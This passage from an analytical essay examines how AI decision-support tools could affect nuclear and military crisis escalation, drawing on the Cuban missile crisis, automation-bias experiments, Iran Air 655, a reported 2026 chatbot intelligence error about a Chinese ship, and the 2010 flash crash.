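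It is unclear how far these preparations went. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive that Savitsky's order never reached the officer responsible for the torpedo. In Plokhy's account, the crew was preparing to fire at the Cony and later closed the torpedo tube doors. Ketov was not on board, and neither Orlov nor the two crewmen Plokhy relies on saw what happened on the conning tower.

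Arkhipov did, but he revealed little. In a 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that the searchlights had dazzled the captain so badly that he could not give orders. Once the captain could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov conceded that a commander might have dived by instinct, and that after diving nobody would have asked whether the shots were aimed at them. He did not mention his own part. He was angry about a newspaper article that had made the nuclear torpedo public, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

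It is not even certain that there was gunfire. Drent rejects the claim that American Tracker aircraft fired machine guns, because they carried none. However, Plokhy's witness blamed a different type of plane, a Neptune, and a signaller on the Cony remembered the Neptune dropping devices that gave off blinding flashes for its cameras. Exhausted men could have mistaken the flashes for an attack.

The rules for using the torpedo are also disputed. According to one Russian account, which Drent considers more credible than the alternative, only the defence minister could authorise a nuclear shot. But the National Security Archive reports that the captains had spoken instructions to fire if an American attack holed the hull. Savitsky would have had to disobey orders to fire under the first rule, but under the second he might only have had to believe that the submarine had been hit.

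Savitsky probably did order the torpedo made ready at least once, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The evidence does not show that Savitsky would have fired it if Arkhipov had been on another submarine. A few minutes and an American signal lamp were also important, and the officer blocking the way down may have mattered too. Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who interviewed Ketov, concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

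### False alarms at Moorestown and Laredo

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators reported that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The unit that normally warned Moorestown about passing satellites had been reassigned for the duration of the crisis, and the radars that should have confirmed the report were not working. The short flight time also left little opportunity to call anyone. NORAD put its whole command on alert, and the alarm ended when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

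That afternoon, the radar at Laredo had just begun operating when its crew mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. Officers at NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which they considered more reliable. Staff there did not correct them, and again no explosion followed.

There is no sign that Soviet officers noticed either alarm. If SAC had responded by launching bombers, Soviet officers would have had to interpret a real military movement on the day their government was backing down. Sagan later found that the official review of the radar programme reported no serious false warnings, although the operators' logbooks recorded at least three incidents.

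### Adding an AI system to the crisis

In a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the political scientist Benjamin Zala warns that AI could be risky in such a crisis even if it only informs the people who decide, particularly through early-warning assessments. Drawing on his account of the Cuban crisis, Assaad and Williams designed their hypothetical advisory system to detect small signs of conflict and lost signals.

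Suppose that in October 1962 each government had a similar system, which merged every available report into one assessment for its leader, and that the people and events were the same. Nobody can test what would have happened, but the incidents differ enough to suggest where such a system would have helped.

The missile tests are an easy case for the American system. With the test schedules and the radar sites in one database, it could have warned the Moorestown operators about the Florida launch and prompted someone in Washington to decide whether the Vandenberg test should go ahead. A Soviet system would have made no difference that day without a satellite to detect the Vandenberg launch. If a satellite had detected it, the system might have combined the launch with reports of warheads arriving at the base, which would have been worse than not detecting the launch at all.

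For Maultsby's flight, the American system would probably have helped a great deal. It could have compared his planned route, his description of the stars and the intercepted radar tracks, and identified a navigation error within minutes. Kennedy could then have told Khrushchev about the error before the fighters met. But this assumes that SAC would have put its most closely guarded intelligence into a shared system, when SAC did not even share that intelligence promptly with the defense secretary.

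A Soviet system could have classified the U-2's flight as an accident or as a threat. Other U-2s from Alaska had strayed into Soviet airspace before, once as recently as August, and this one was alone, wandering and calling for help on an emergency channel. But the system would also have had reports that British bombers had gone to 15 minutes' readiness. Although the head of Bomber Command had ordered this without the prime minister's authority, from Moscow it would have looked like part of an allied plan. Software that searched for a common explanation for both events might have treated the U-2 as a final reconnaissance flight before an attack.

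Of these events, Anderson's death is the one where the American system would most likely have done harm. Officers in Cuba had acted on their own, but none of Washington's data showed this important fact. The system would have had evidence of a Soviet missile, a Soviet crew and a tougher letter from Khrushchev on the same morning, and the natural inference was that Moscow had decided to escalate. Kennedy could wait without knowing who had given the order, but a confident assessment that blamed Khrushchev would have made waiting harder to defend to his advisers.

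AI would have made little difference to B-59. An American system would have had no record of the nuclear torpedoes, so it would probably have rated the signalling charges as safe. On the submarine, software trained on underwater explosions might have distinguished practice charges from real ones, but it would have needed power, and the submarine was down to emergency lighting. The captain had no radio contact, so advice from Moscow could not have reached him either.

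The Moorestown alarm would have been easy to explain if the system had tracked which tape was running and where the satellites were. Attaching the source to each report would also have prevented the confusion over Laredo. But the result could have been much worse if the simulated missile had entered the system as a real one. A launch the day after Anderson's death would have looked like further Soviet escalation, and the operators at Moorestown would have had only minutes to correct an assessment that had already reached the president.

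More broadly, a system might underestimate how often unrelated things go wrong at once. Suppose it monitors 200 kinds of military activity, and on a normal day each independently has a 0.1% chance of producing something strange but innocent. Three or more such events would coincide on about one day in 900. If a crisis raised each chance to 1%, because crews are tired and forces are doing unfamiliar things, three or more would coincide on about one day in three. A tenfold increase in the chance of each event would therefore make the coincidence almost 300 times as common.

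A system trained on peacetime data would therefore rate a day like 27 October as almost impossible unless something connected the events. Developers could correct for this if they knew how often innocent events occur during an alert, but there have been few alerts, and the records of them may be wrong. For example, the official review of the Cuban radars reported that they produced no serious false warnings, and a system trained on that review would have reproduced the claim.

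Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also contributed to Erskine's collection, are more hopeful. Using the Cuban crisis in their own thought experiment, they argue that AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. A system built for this purpose might have helped Kennedy see how a stray U-2 looked from Moscow. It would have had more difficulty interpreting Anderson's death, which did not result from a decision by the Soviet government. They also warn that relying too heavily on AI could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

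Zala proposes limiting the uses of AI-assisted warning data, giving priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack or checking compliance with arms control agreements. In 1962, a similar limit might have allowed the software to trace an aircraft or identify a satellite, but not to estimate whether Khrushchev intended to fight. That would have kept most of the benefits in the thought experiment and avoided its worst result. Such a limit would be hard to maintain, because a president in a crisis mainly wants to know what the other side intends.

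### What the crisis can and cannot prove

The crisis shows that unrelated accidents can coincide at the worst time, and that leaders may learn of them late or not at all. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled Savitsky that night, and Khrushchev had not controlled the officers who shot down Anderson. This weakens the argument of McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been small because of the "prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". The story of B-59 did not become public until 1995.

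These incidents do not prove that war was close. Most ended without setting off another, so they are better evidence of how errors begin than of how they spread from one state to the other. For an error to spread, the Soviets would have had to react to an American mistake, and the Americans to that reaction. Maultsby's flight came nearest to this, with fighters from both sides in the air, but it ended when he glided home. A single crisis that ended peacefully also cannot show how often similar ones would end in war, since the outcome could have been due to good judgement or good luck.

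Hindsight weakens the thought experiment. Anyone who runs it today already knows about the bear, the test tape and the northern lights, so it is easy to imagine software finding the right explanation. In 1962 the system would have had to choose between innocent causes and an attack without that knowledge, and some of the evidence it needed was in a logbook at Moorestown or on the bridge of a submarine.

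## How people and AI advice affect each other

Some of the false alarms of October 1962 ended because an officer could check with someone who had other information. At Volk Field, a call to Duluth stopped nuclear-armed fighters before they took off. Governments that promise to keep humans in control of AI-supported decisions are counting on a similar check, which works only if the person can still reach a different conclusion when the software is wrong.

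### Why a human check is not independent

Two checks are independent if a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. Suppose a warning system is wrong in 1% of cases, and a reviewer who works independently catches 90% of its mistakes. Mistakes then get through in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Now suppose the reviewer sees the system's answer first and, half the time, accepts it without checking. The reviewer now catches only 45% of the mistakes, and 5.5 get through in every 1,000 cases, even though the software and the reviewer's skill have not changed.

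Experience with a system also changes how carefully people check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore lead to more uncaught mistakes. For example, if software is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, 1 mistake per 1,000 cases gets through. If developers cut the error rate to 0.2%, but reviewers became so used to correct answers that they caught only 40% of mistakes, 1.2 per 1,000 would get through.

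Using AI may also leave fewer people to notice mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Most people in the larger cell probably did not have the job of catching mistakes, but any of them might have noticed one.

People influence the software in turn. An analyst decides what to ask it, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. The analyst's report may then go into a database that the software searches when it answers later questions.

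Psychologists distinguish two ways of misjudging a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

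Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. The right level of trust depends on the task, so a well-calibrated officer might accept software's prediction of where a missile will land but question its explanation of why the adversary fired. Good calibration doesn't prevent every mistake, because someone who follows a system that is right 95% of the time will follow wrong advice in one case out of 20. A single bad decision is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, and researchers need many decisions to measure it.

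### The nine-country experiment

The largest such study in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Those from China and Russia all lived in cities.

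Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right, which produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they received no advice.

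Because participants answered before they saw the advice, a change of answer is good evidence that the advice influenced them. But many users of real decision-support systems see the advice first and never form a separate opinion, so the design may understate how much advice influences people.

The main finding was that people's reliance on AI advice varied nonlinearly with their AI background. Those with the least background were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Participants were also more likely to change their answers when the source of the advice had been extensively tested.

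Familiarity and everyday experience made up four-fifths of the index of "background", and factual knowledge made up the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about how experts would behave.

### West Point cadets and the public

Most members of the public do not identify military aircraft as part of their jobs, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

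Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
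| Rounds with AI advice that the researchers counted as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. They are about twice as high as the figures above them because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, which were roughly half of all rounds. By both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

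The public's practice score of 52% is about what people would get by tossing a coin, since there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice, especially from a well-tested source, so some of what the researchers counted as bias may have been sensible. Differences in skill probably don't explain the whole gap, because it remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

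The aversion figures are harder to trust. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice. The researchers describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that they included the others too. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet. The paper's total is 516. If about half of these had correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice, which is implausible for people who were right 77% of the time in practice.

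Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from one had not reduced the other. Neither conclusion is reliable if the count includes people who simply agreed with the advice. The cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so the count could also mask a real difference between the groups.

The researchers argue that cadets are better calibrated, based partly on how the cadets responded to descriptions of the source of advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The young members of the public responded about equally to all the descriptions. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI in general. More of them disagreed than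 agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

In this experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice separately from its description, so the source described as well tested was wrong just as often as the one described as untested. The cadets were responding to the description. Trusting a tested system more than an untested one is usually sensible, but people who rely on such descriptions can be misled when they are false.

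The experiment also leaves out much of what makes a crisis difficult. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the cadets had yet to serve as officers. The design could not measure errors of omission. Most importantly, participants in the easy rounds could see the evidence. A president who reads that an adversary is preparing to attack is closer to the position of participants in the harder rounds, who could not verify the answer, and the researchers excluded those rounds from this analysis for that reason. The results are encouraging about trained people who can check the software's advice, but they do not show how the same people would act if they couldn't check it.

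An army can also depend too much on AI even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff might trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because standing procedures require it. They think this distinction between individual bias and procedure matters for Lavender, the Israeli targeting tool. Early reports described operators who had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong and attribute the tool's use to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training for operators would have changed little.

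### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft used the same airport, and the crew had heard that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

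The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the system's recordings showed a civilian transponder code and a steady climb. But an operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment had picked up a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After the crew began to treat the airliner as an F-14, sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large displays did not show its altitude, so during a gun battle someone had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to find out whether it was climbing.

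The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. They called this "scenario fulfillment". A different reading was possible, since the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

In the Navy's account, Aegis supplied correct measurements, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was, and the sailors who reported a descent thought they were passing on what the system showed. This fits poorly with the description by Kahn and colleagues, who say that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, and who treat the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped an officer who had heard the wrong altitude from a colleague, but more trust in Aegis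 would not have.

After USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, investigators faulted members of its crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Both cruisers used Aegis, and both crews expected an attack and found what looked like evidence of one. No single instruction to trust the systems more or less could have addressed both cases.

An expectation is especially dangerous when people count it twice as evidence. For example, an officer who fears an attack may, because of that fear, interpret ambiguous altitude data as a descent, and then treat the descent as a further reason to expect an attack.

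### How one error can look like confirmation

The earlier alarm example shows how much such double counting can matter. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. In quiet times, one alarm therefore makes an attack about 9% likely, and a second independent alarm raises this to about 91%.

Now suppose the second warning is a report an analyst wrote from the first sensor's data. The analyst would have written the same report whether the alarm was true or false, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 9%. A commander who mistakes it for independent confirmation will put the probability at 91%. State A's standing orders set a 50% threshold, so the bombers will take off when they should have stayed on the ground.

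Real sources often share some weaknesses but not all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards or sources fail at once because of a hidden weakness they share. Suppose that each of two sensors still gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack, but some of these false alarms come from a shared fault that sets off both. The table shows how likely an attack is once both have sounded.

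| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from the shared fault | Probability of an attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| One in ten | 48% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

If a shared fault causes just one in ten of each sensor's false alarms, that is enough to bring the probability below the threshold. Two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on about one in 10,000 quiet occasions. The shared fault would set off both on one in 1,000, so it would cause most of the joint false alarms. A government could test each sensor thoroughly, find that both met their specifications, and still badly misjudge what it means when they agree.

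The same reasoning applies to people and language models. If a chatbot misreads an intercepted message and an analyst approves its summary without opening the message, the two amount to one source. A second chatbot may add little if it searches the same database. If the analyst's report goes into that database, the error can return when another user asks about the subject and receives an answer that cites the report as evidence. Someone who counted the original summary, the report and the new answer as independent alarms would multiply the odds by 99 three times and be 99.9% sure of an attack that was still only 9% likely.

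Intelligence agencies call this problem circular reporting and knew about it long before they had chatbots. The usual defence is to trace each claim to its source.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The article relied on unnamed sources, and the other published accounts mostly repeat its reporting.

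*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

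Some of these details have more support than others. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

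Accounts also differ on who made the mistake. The summary of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the accounts closest to CNN's wording attribute it to the chatbot. Both can be right, since the chatbot produced the wrong answer and the analyst put it into a report.

The report resembled the second warning in the alarm example. A commander would normally assume that a standard report contains an analyst's own assessment of the evidence, and this one apparently drew on both public and secret sources, but its central claim depended on a single inference by a chatbot. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. In the West Point experiment, cadets gave more weight to a source with a good description even though it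 was no more accurate, and the format may have influenced the report's readers in the same way.

The published accounts do not establish that the analyst had automation bias in the strict sense. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not detect the error, but it is unclear what checks the analyst made or what evidence was available to contradict the chatbot. If the report did not mention AI, the commanders who acted on it were trusting a colleague, and training in how far to trust machines would not have warned them.

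### One unchecked mistake or interactive complexity?

Most of what CNN described was a simple chain. A chatbot gave a wrong answer, an analyst passed it on, and commanders prepared to act. Each step followed from the one before in the expected order, as in what Perrow called a linear system, and the ICRC's term "cascading errors" fits. The chain didn't need a second fault to occur at the same time as the first. Anyone who compared the chatbot's answer with the underlying intelligence could apparently have found the mistake, as officials eventually did.

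The system was also loosely coupled. A cargo ship is slow, and the preparations left officials enough time to re-examine the report even after planes were in the air, whereas Gettysburg's captain had about a minute.

One part of the episode does resemble interactive complexity. A standard format helps readers find information quickly, and it used to be reasonable evidence that a trained person had done the analysis, because writing such a report took work. Once AI could produce the format in seconds, that evidence lost much of its value, but readers had no easy way to notice. A tool meant to save writing time had weakened an unplanned safeguard. Combining public and classified material may have created another hidden connection, if the chatbot linked two unrelated facts, but the published accounts don't explain how it reached its conclusion.

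On the available evidence, the episode looks like one unchecked mistake that a hidden dependence made more convincing. It supports the argument that AI advice can be dangerous in a crisis, but does little to support the stronger claim that the danger comes from complex interactions. A rule requiring someone to check the original source before an armed boarding might have stopped the episode at the start, however complicated the rest of the system was.

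It also doesn't show what would have happened after a boarding. In a similar dispute in 1993, which involved no AI, the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces shadowed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The Chinese government was furious, but the dispute ended without fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent, in the middle of a regional war, would have been more dangerous. Still, for the mistake to lead to a war between the two countries, at least Chinese leaders would have had to respond with force and American leaders would have had to fight back instead of admitting the error.

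CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The published accounts do not give the wording of the analyst's question, which could have prompted the answer, or explain why officials took a second look. That second look may have been a routine safeguard that worked, though late, or the military may have been lucky that someone happened to be suspicious.

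It is also unclear how common such errors are. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable mistakes, and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI errors in target selection. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was short of staff at about the same time, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to a government audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

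The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and neither appears to have given a public account since. The Chinese government does not seem to have commented either, although Feng quotes Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to cooperate to keep such failures from becoming security crises.

The main official response so far is a September letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate this episode and the strike on the school in Minab. They also asked the investigators to find out whether the military had kept quiet about other serious failures of AI-supported targeting. The senators relied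 on public reports and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter does not confirm CNN's account.

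## Speed and automatic responses

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship shortly before the planned boarding. A second sensor reading, a phone call or a change of mind can stop an error from growing, but only if it comes before the next event.

The danger depends on how long one round of action and reaction takes compared with how long people need to understand what is happening. Suppose leaders need an hour to realise that their forces and the adversary's are reacting to each other, and that the loop gain is 1.2. If a round takes 30 minutes, two rounds pass in that hour and the reaction grows to 1.44 times its original size, but if a round takes five minutes, 12 rounds pass and it grows to almost nine times its original size.

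Speed alone does not make a feedback loop escalate. If each reaction is 0.6 times as large as the one before, the reaction will shrink to about 0.2% of its original size after 12 rounds, and faster rounds will only end it sooner. But speed can do harm when the reactions that would calm a crisis are slow, as in July 1914, when Russia mobilised before Grey had finished his offer to Germany. Speeding up military measures without speeding up diplomacy makes that mismatch worse.

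### The minutes in a missile warning

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If the president wants to launch American missiles before the attack lands, several steps have to fit into that half-hour. The table gives one possible breakdown of the time. The assessment time comes from a real alarm, and the other times are assumed.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
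|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and report it | 2 | Assumed |
| Officers assess the warning | 6 | Roughly the length of the 1979 NORAD alarm, by Brown's account |
| Staff reach the president and explain the situation | 7 | Assumed |
| The order goes out and the missiles leave their silos | 8 | Assumed |
| Left for the president to decide | 7 | The remainder of 30 minutes |

The result is at the top end of the three to seven minutes Carter would have had in the story about Brzezinski's phone calls.

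Software could shorten some of these steps. If it cut the assessment from six minutes to two, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But if a submarine fired from close enough for its missile to arrive in 15 minutes, the president would have no time to decide even with an instant assessment, because the other steps would still take 17 minutes. SIPRI makes the same point about neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles have a short distance to travel.

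The deadline is also partly a choice, because it applies only to a government that intends to launch before the incoming missiles land. France, for example, has no such policy. SIPRI expects technologically advanced nuclear states to keep some forces that could survive a first strike, at least in the near term, so their leaders could in principle wait for proof of an attack. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become easier to destroy as AI makes them easier to find, which would give those countries' leaders more reason to act quickly.

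For now, the United States seems to be bringing AI into nuclear operations slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that this use is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some projects continue, including work to protect nuclear communications from hackers.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

Supporters of military AI argue that faster analysis gives decision-makers more time and better information. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories, make this case for conflicts in space, where they think AI could strengthen deterrence by speeding up threat assessment. SIPRI is concerned that if AI pushes militaries to react faster, leaders may instead have less time and make more mistakes.

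Faster analysis and response can raise or lower the risk of escalation, depending on how each side uses the time it saves. In a hypothetical crisis, State B could strike 60 minutes after its launchers start to move. State A needs 30 minutes to analyse the movement and 10 to carry out an order.

| | A's analysis takes | B could strike after | A must decide by | Time A's leader has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
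| No software | 30 min | 60 min | minute 50 | 20 min |
| A has software | 10 min | 60 min | minute 50 | 40 min |
| Both have software, and B uses it to act sooner | 10 min | 40 min | minute 30 | 20 min |

In the last row, A's leader has 20 minutes to think, as long as before either side bought software, but decides at minute 30 instead of minute 50. If B's government needs 45 minutes to send word that the movement is an exercise, its message would arrive in time in the first two cases but too late in the third. A shorter timeline eliminates slow checks like this first, and a leader who still has 20 minutes to think may not notice that a check is missing.

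The example assumes that B uses all the time it saves to act faster. If it used half, A's leader would have 30 minutes, which is better than having no software. No one has measured how real militaries divide the time, though the Pentagon's 2026 strategy emphasizes speed, which suggests that the US military favors acting faster.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automatic systems reacting to one another faster than people could follow is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the findings at length and add an analysis of every trade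 in the market where the crash began.

That market was for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already swinging widely that afternoon, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

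At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted the contracts, and others were high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells rapidly and holds little for long. A third group bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the underlying shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing offers covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

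The 9% rule made a feedback loop possible because volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. When fast traders pass contracts back and forth, volume rises, so the program sells more. If each contract it sells changes hands five times within the next minute, volume rises by five contracts and the program sells an extra 0.45, so the effect shrinks with each round. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the program sells an extra 1.08, and its sales keep growing until it has nothing left to sell.

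At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this automatically when a chain of pending orders is about to move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied almost at once and began to rise.

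The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening to the market. It helped because it interrupted the chain of automatic sales and let buyers' orders collect before trading resumed.

The trouble continued in individual shares and funds, where falling prices set off more automatic sell orders and buyers were scarce. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

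Kirilenko and colleagues found evidence against blaming the fast traders for the crash. The relation between these traders' trading and price changes was the same as on the three days before, and they bought more than they sold while prices fell. But they were too small to absorb the sale. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and 75,000 were on offer. The official account agrees, but it is not fully independent, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of the same study. The data company Nanex disputes the large seller's role, arguing that its orders never forced a trade, but other researchers found that about half of the seller's orders were to sell at whatever price was available.

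### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former American soldier, gave the best-known account of the military version of this problem in his book *Army of None*, which devotes a part to "flash war". Rival militaries, like rival traders, feel pressure to hand decisions to machines because the slower side loses. They keep their programs secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' machines will interact. If the machines react to each other in an unexpected way, fighting could spread before any commander understands why it started, and no outside body could pause it the way an exchange can halt trading.

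The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* applies the argument to AI advisers. It compares escalation to selling in a falling market, where choices that are sensible for each participant can ruin them all. Software built to win the immediate battle may recommend a step that starts a larger war. The paper also argues that a human decision would probably not break the loop. During the 2010 flash crash, people who saw prices collapsing sold too, and a commander with minutes to respond to a reported invasion might approve whatever the software proposed.

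The strongest similarity is that two hostile states, like the markets for shares and funds, have no single authority that can stop everyone at once, though the states could agree on pauses in advance. The five-second pause worked in the E-mini because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which could halt it. Shares and funds trade in many places, and there the disorder lasted longer. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research showing that the funds whose trading was spread most widely across venues were the most likely to sell at absurd prices.

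Markets can also undo some of the damage. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades after the crash, but a military cannot reverse the sinking of a ship. Falling prices attract buyers because the companies are still worth about as much as they were that morning. In a crisis, leaders' fear of war provides a similar damping feedback, but deaths may weaken it by creating a demand for revenge.

Unlike automated trades, which finish in a fraction of a second with no person involved, most military actions need people or time, such as a crew to fly a bomber or hours to move a ship. In 2020 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, classified military AI by whether it acts at machine speed and whether it moves physically. Defences against hacking, jamming, and incoming rockets and missiles have to respond at machine speed. Decision-support systems work slowly enough for a person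 to take part, and the foundation rates their escalation risk as limited, though it cautions that the person may not understand the advice.

A flash war that ends before anyone could object is plausible mainly between automated systems that attack or retaliate without an order. It would most likely start in cyber operations. Interceptors are less worrying because shooting down a missile does not by itself harm the other side, although they can hit the wrong aircraft. If two presidents had to approve each response, escalation could approach that speed only if both accepted their software's advice almost without reading it. Many analysts still fear such a war, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks they expect from military AI.

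### RAND's 2020 wargame

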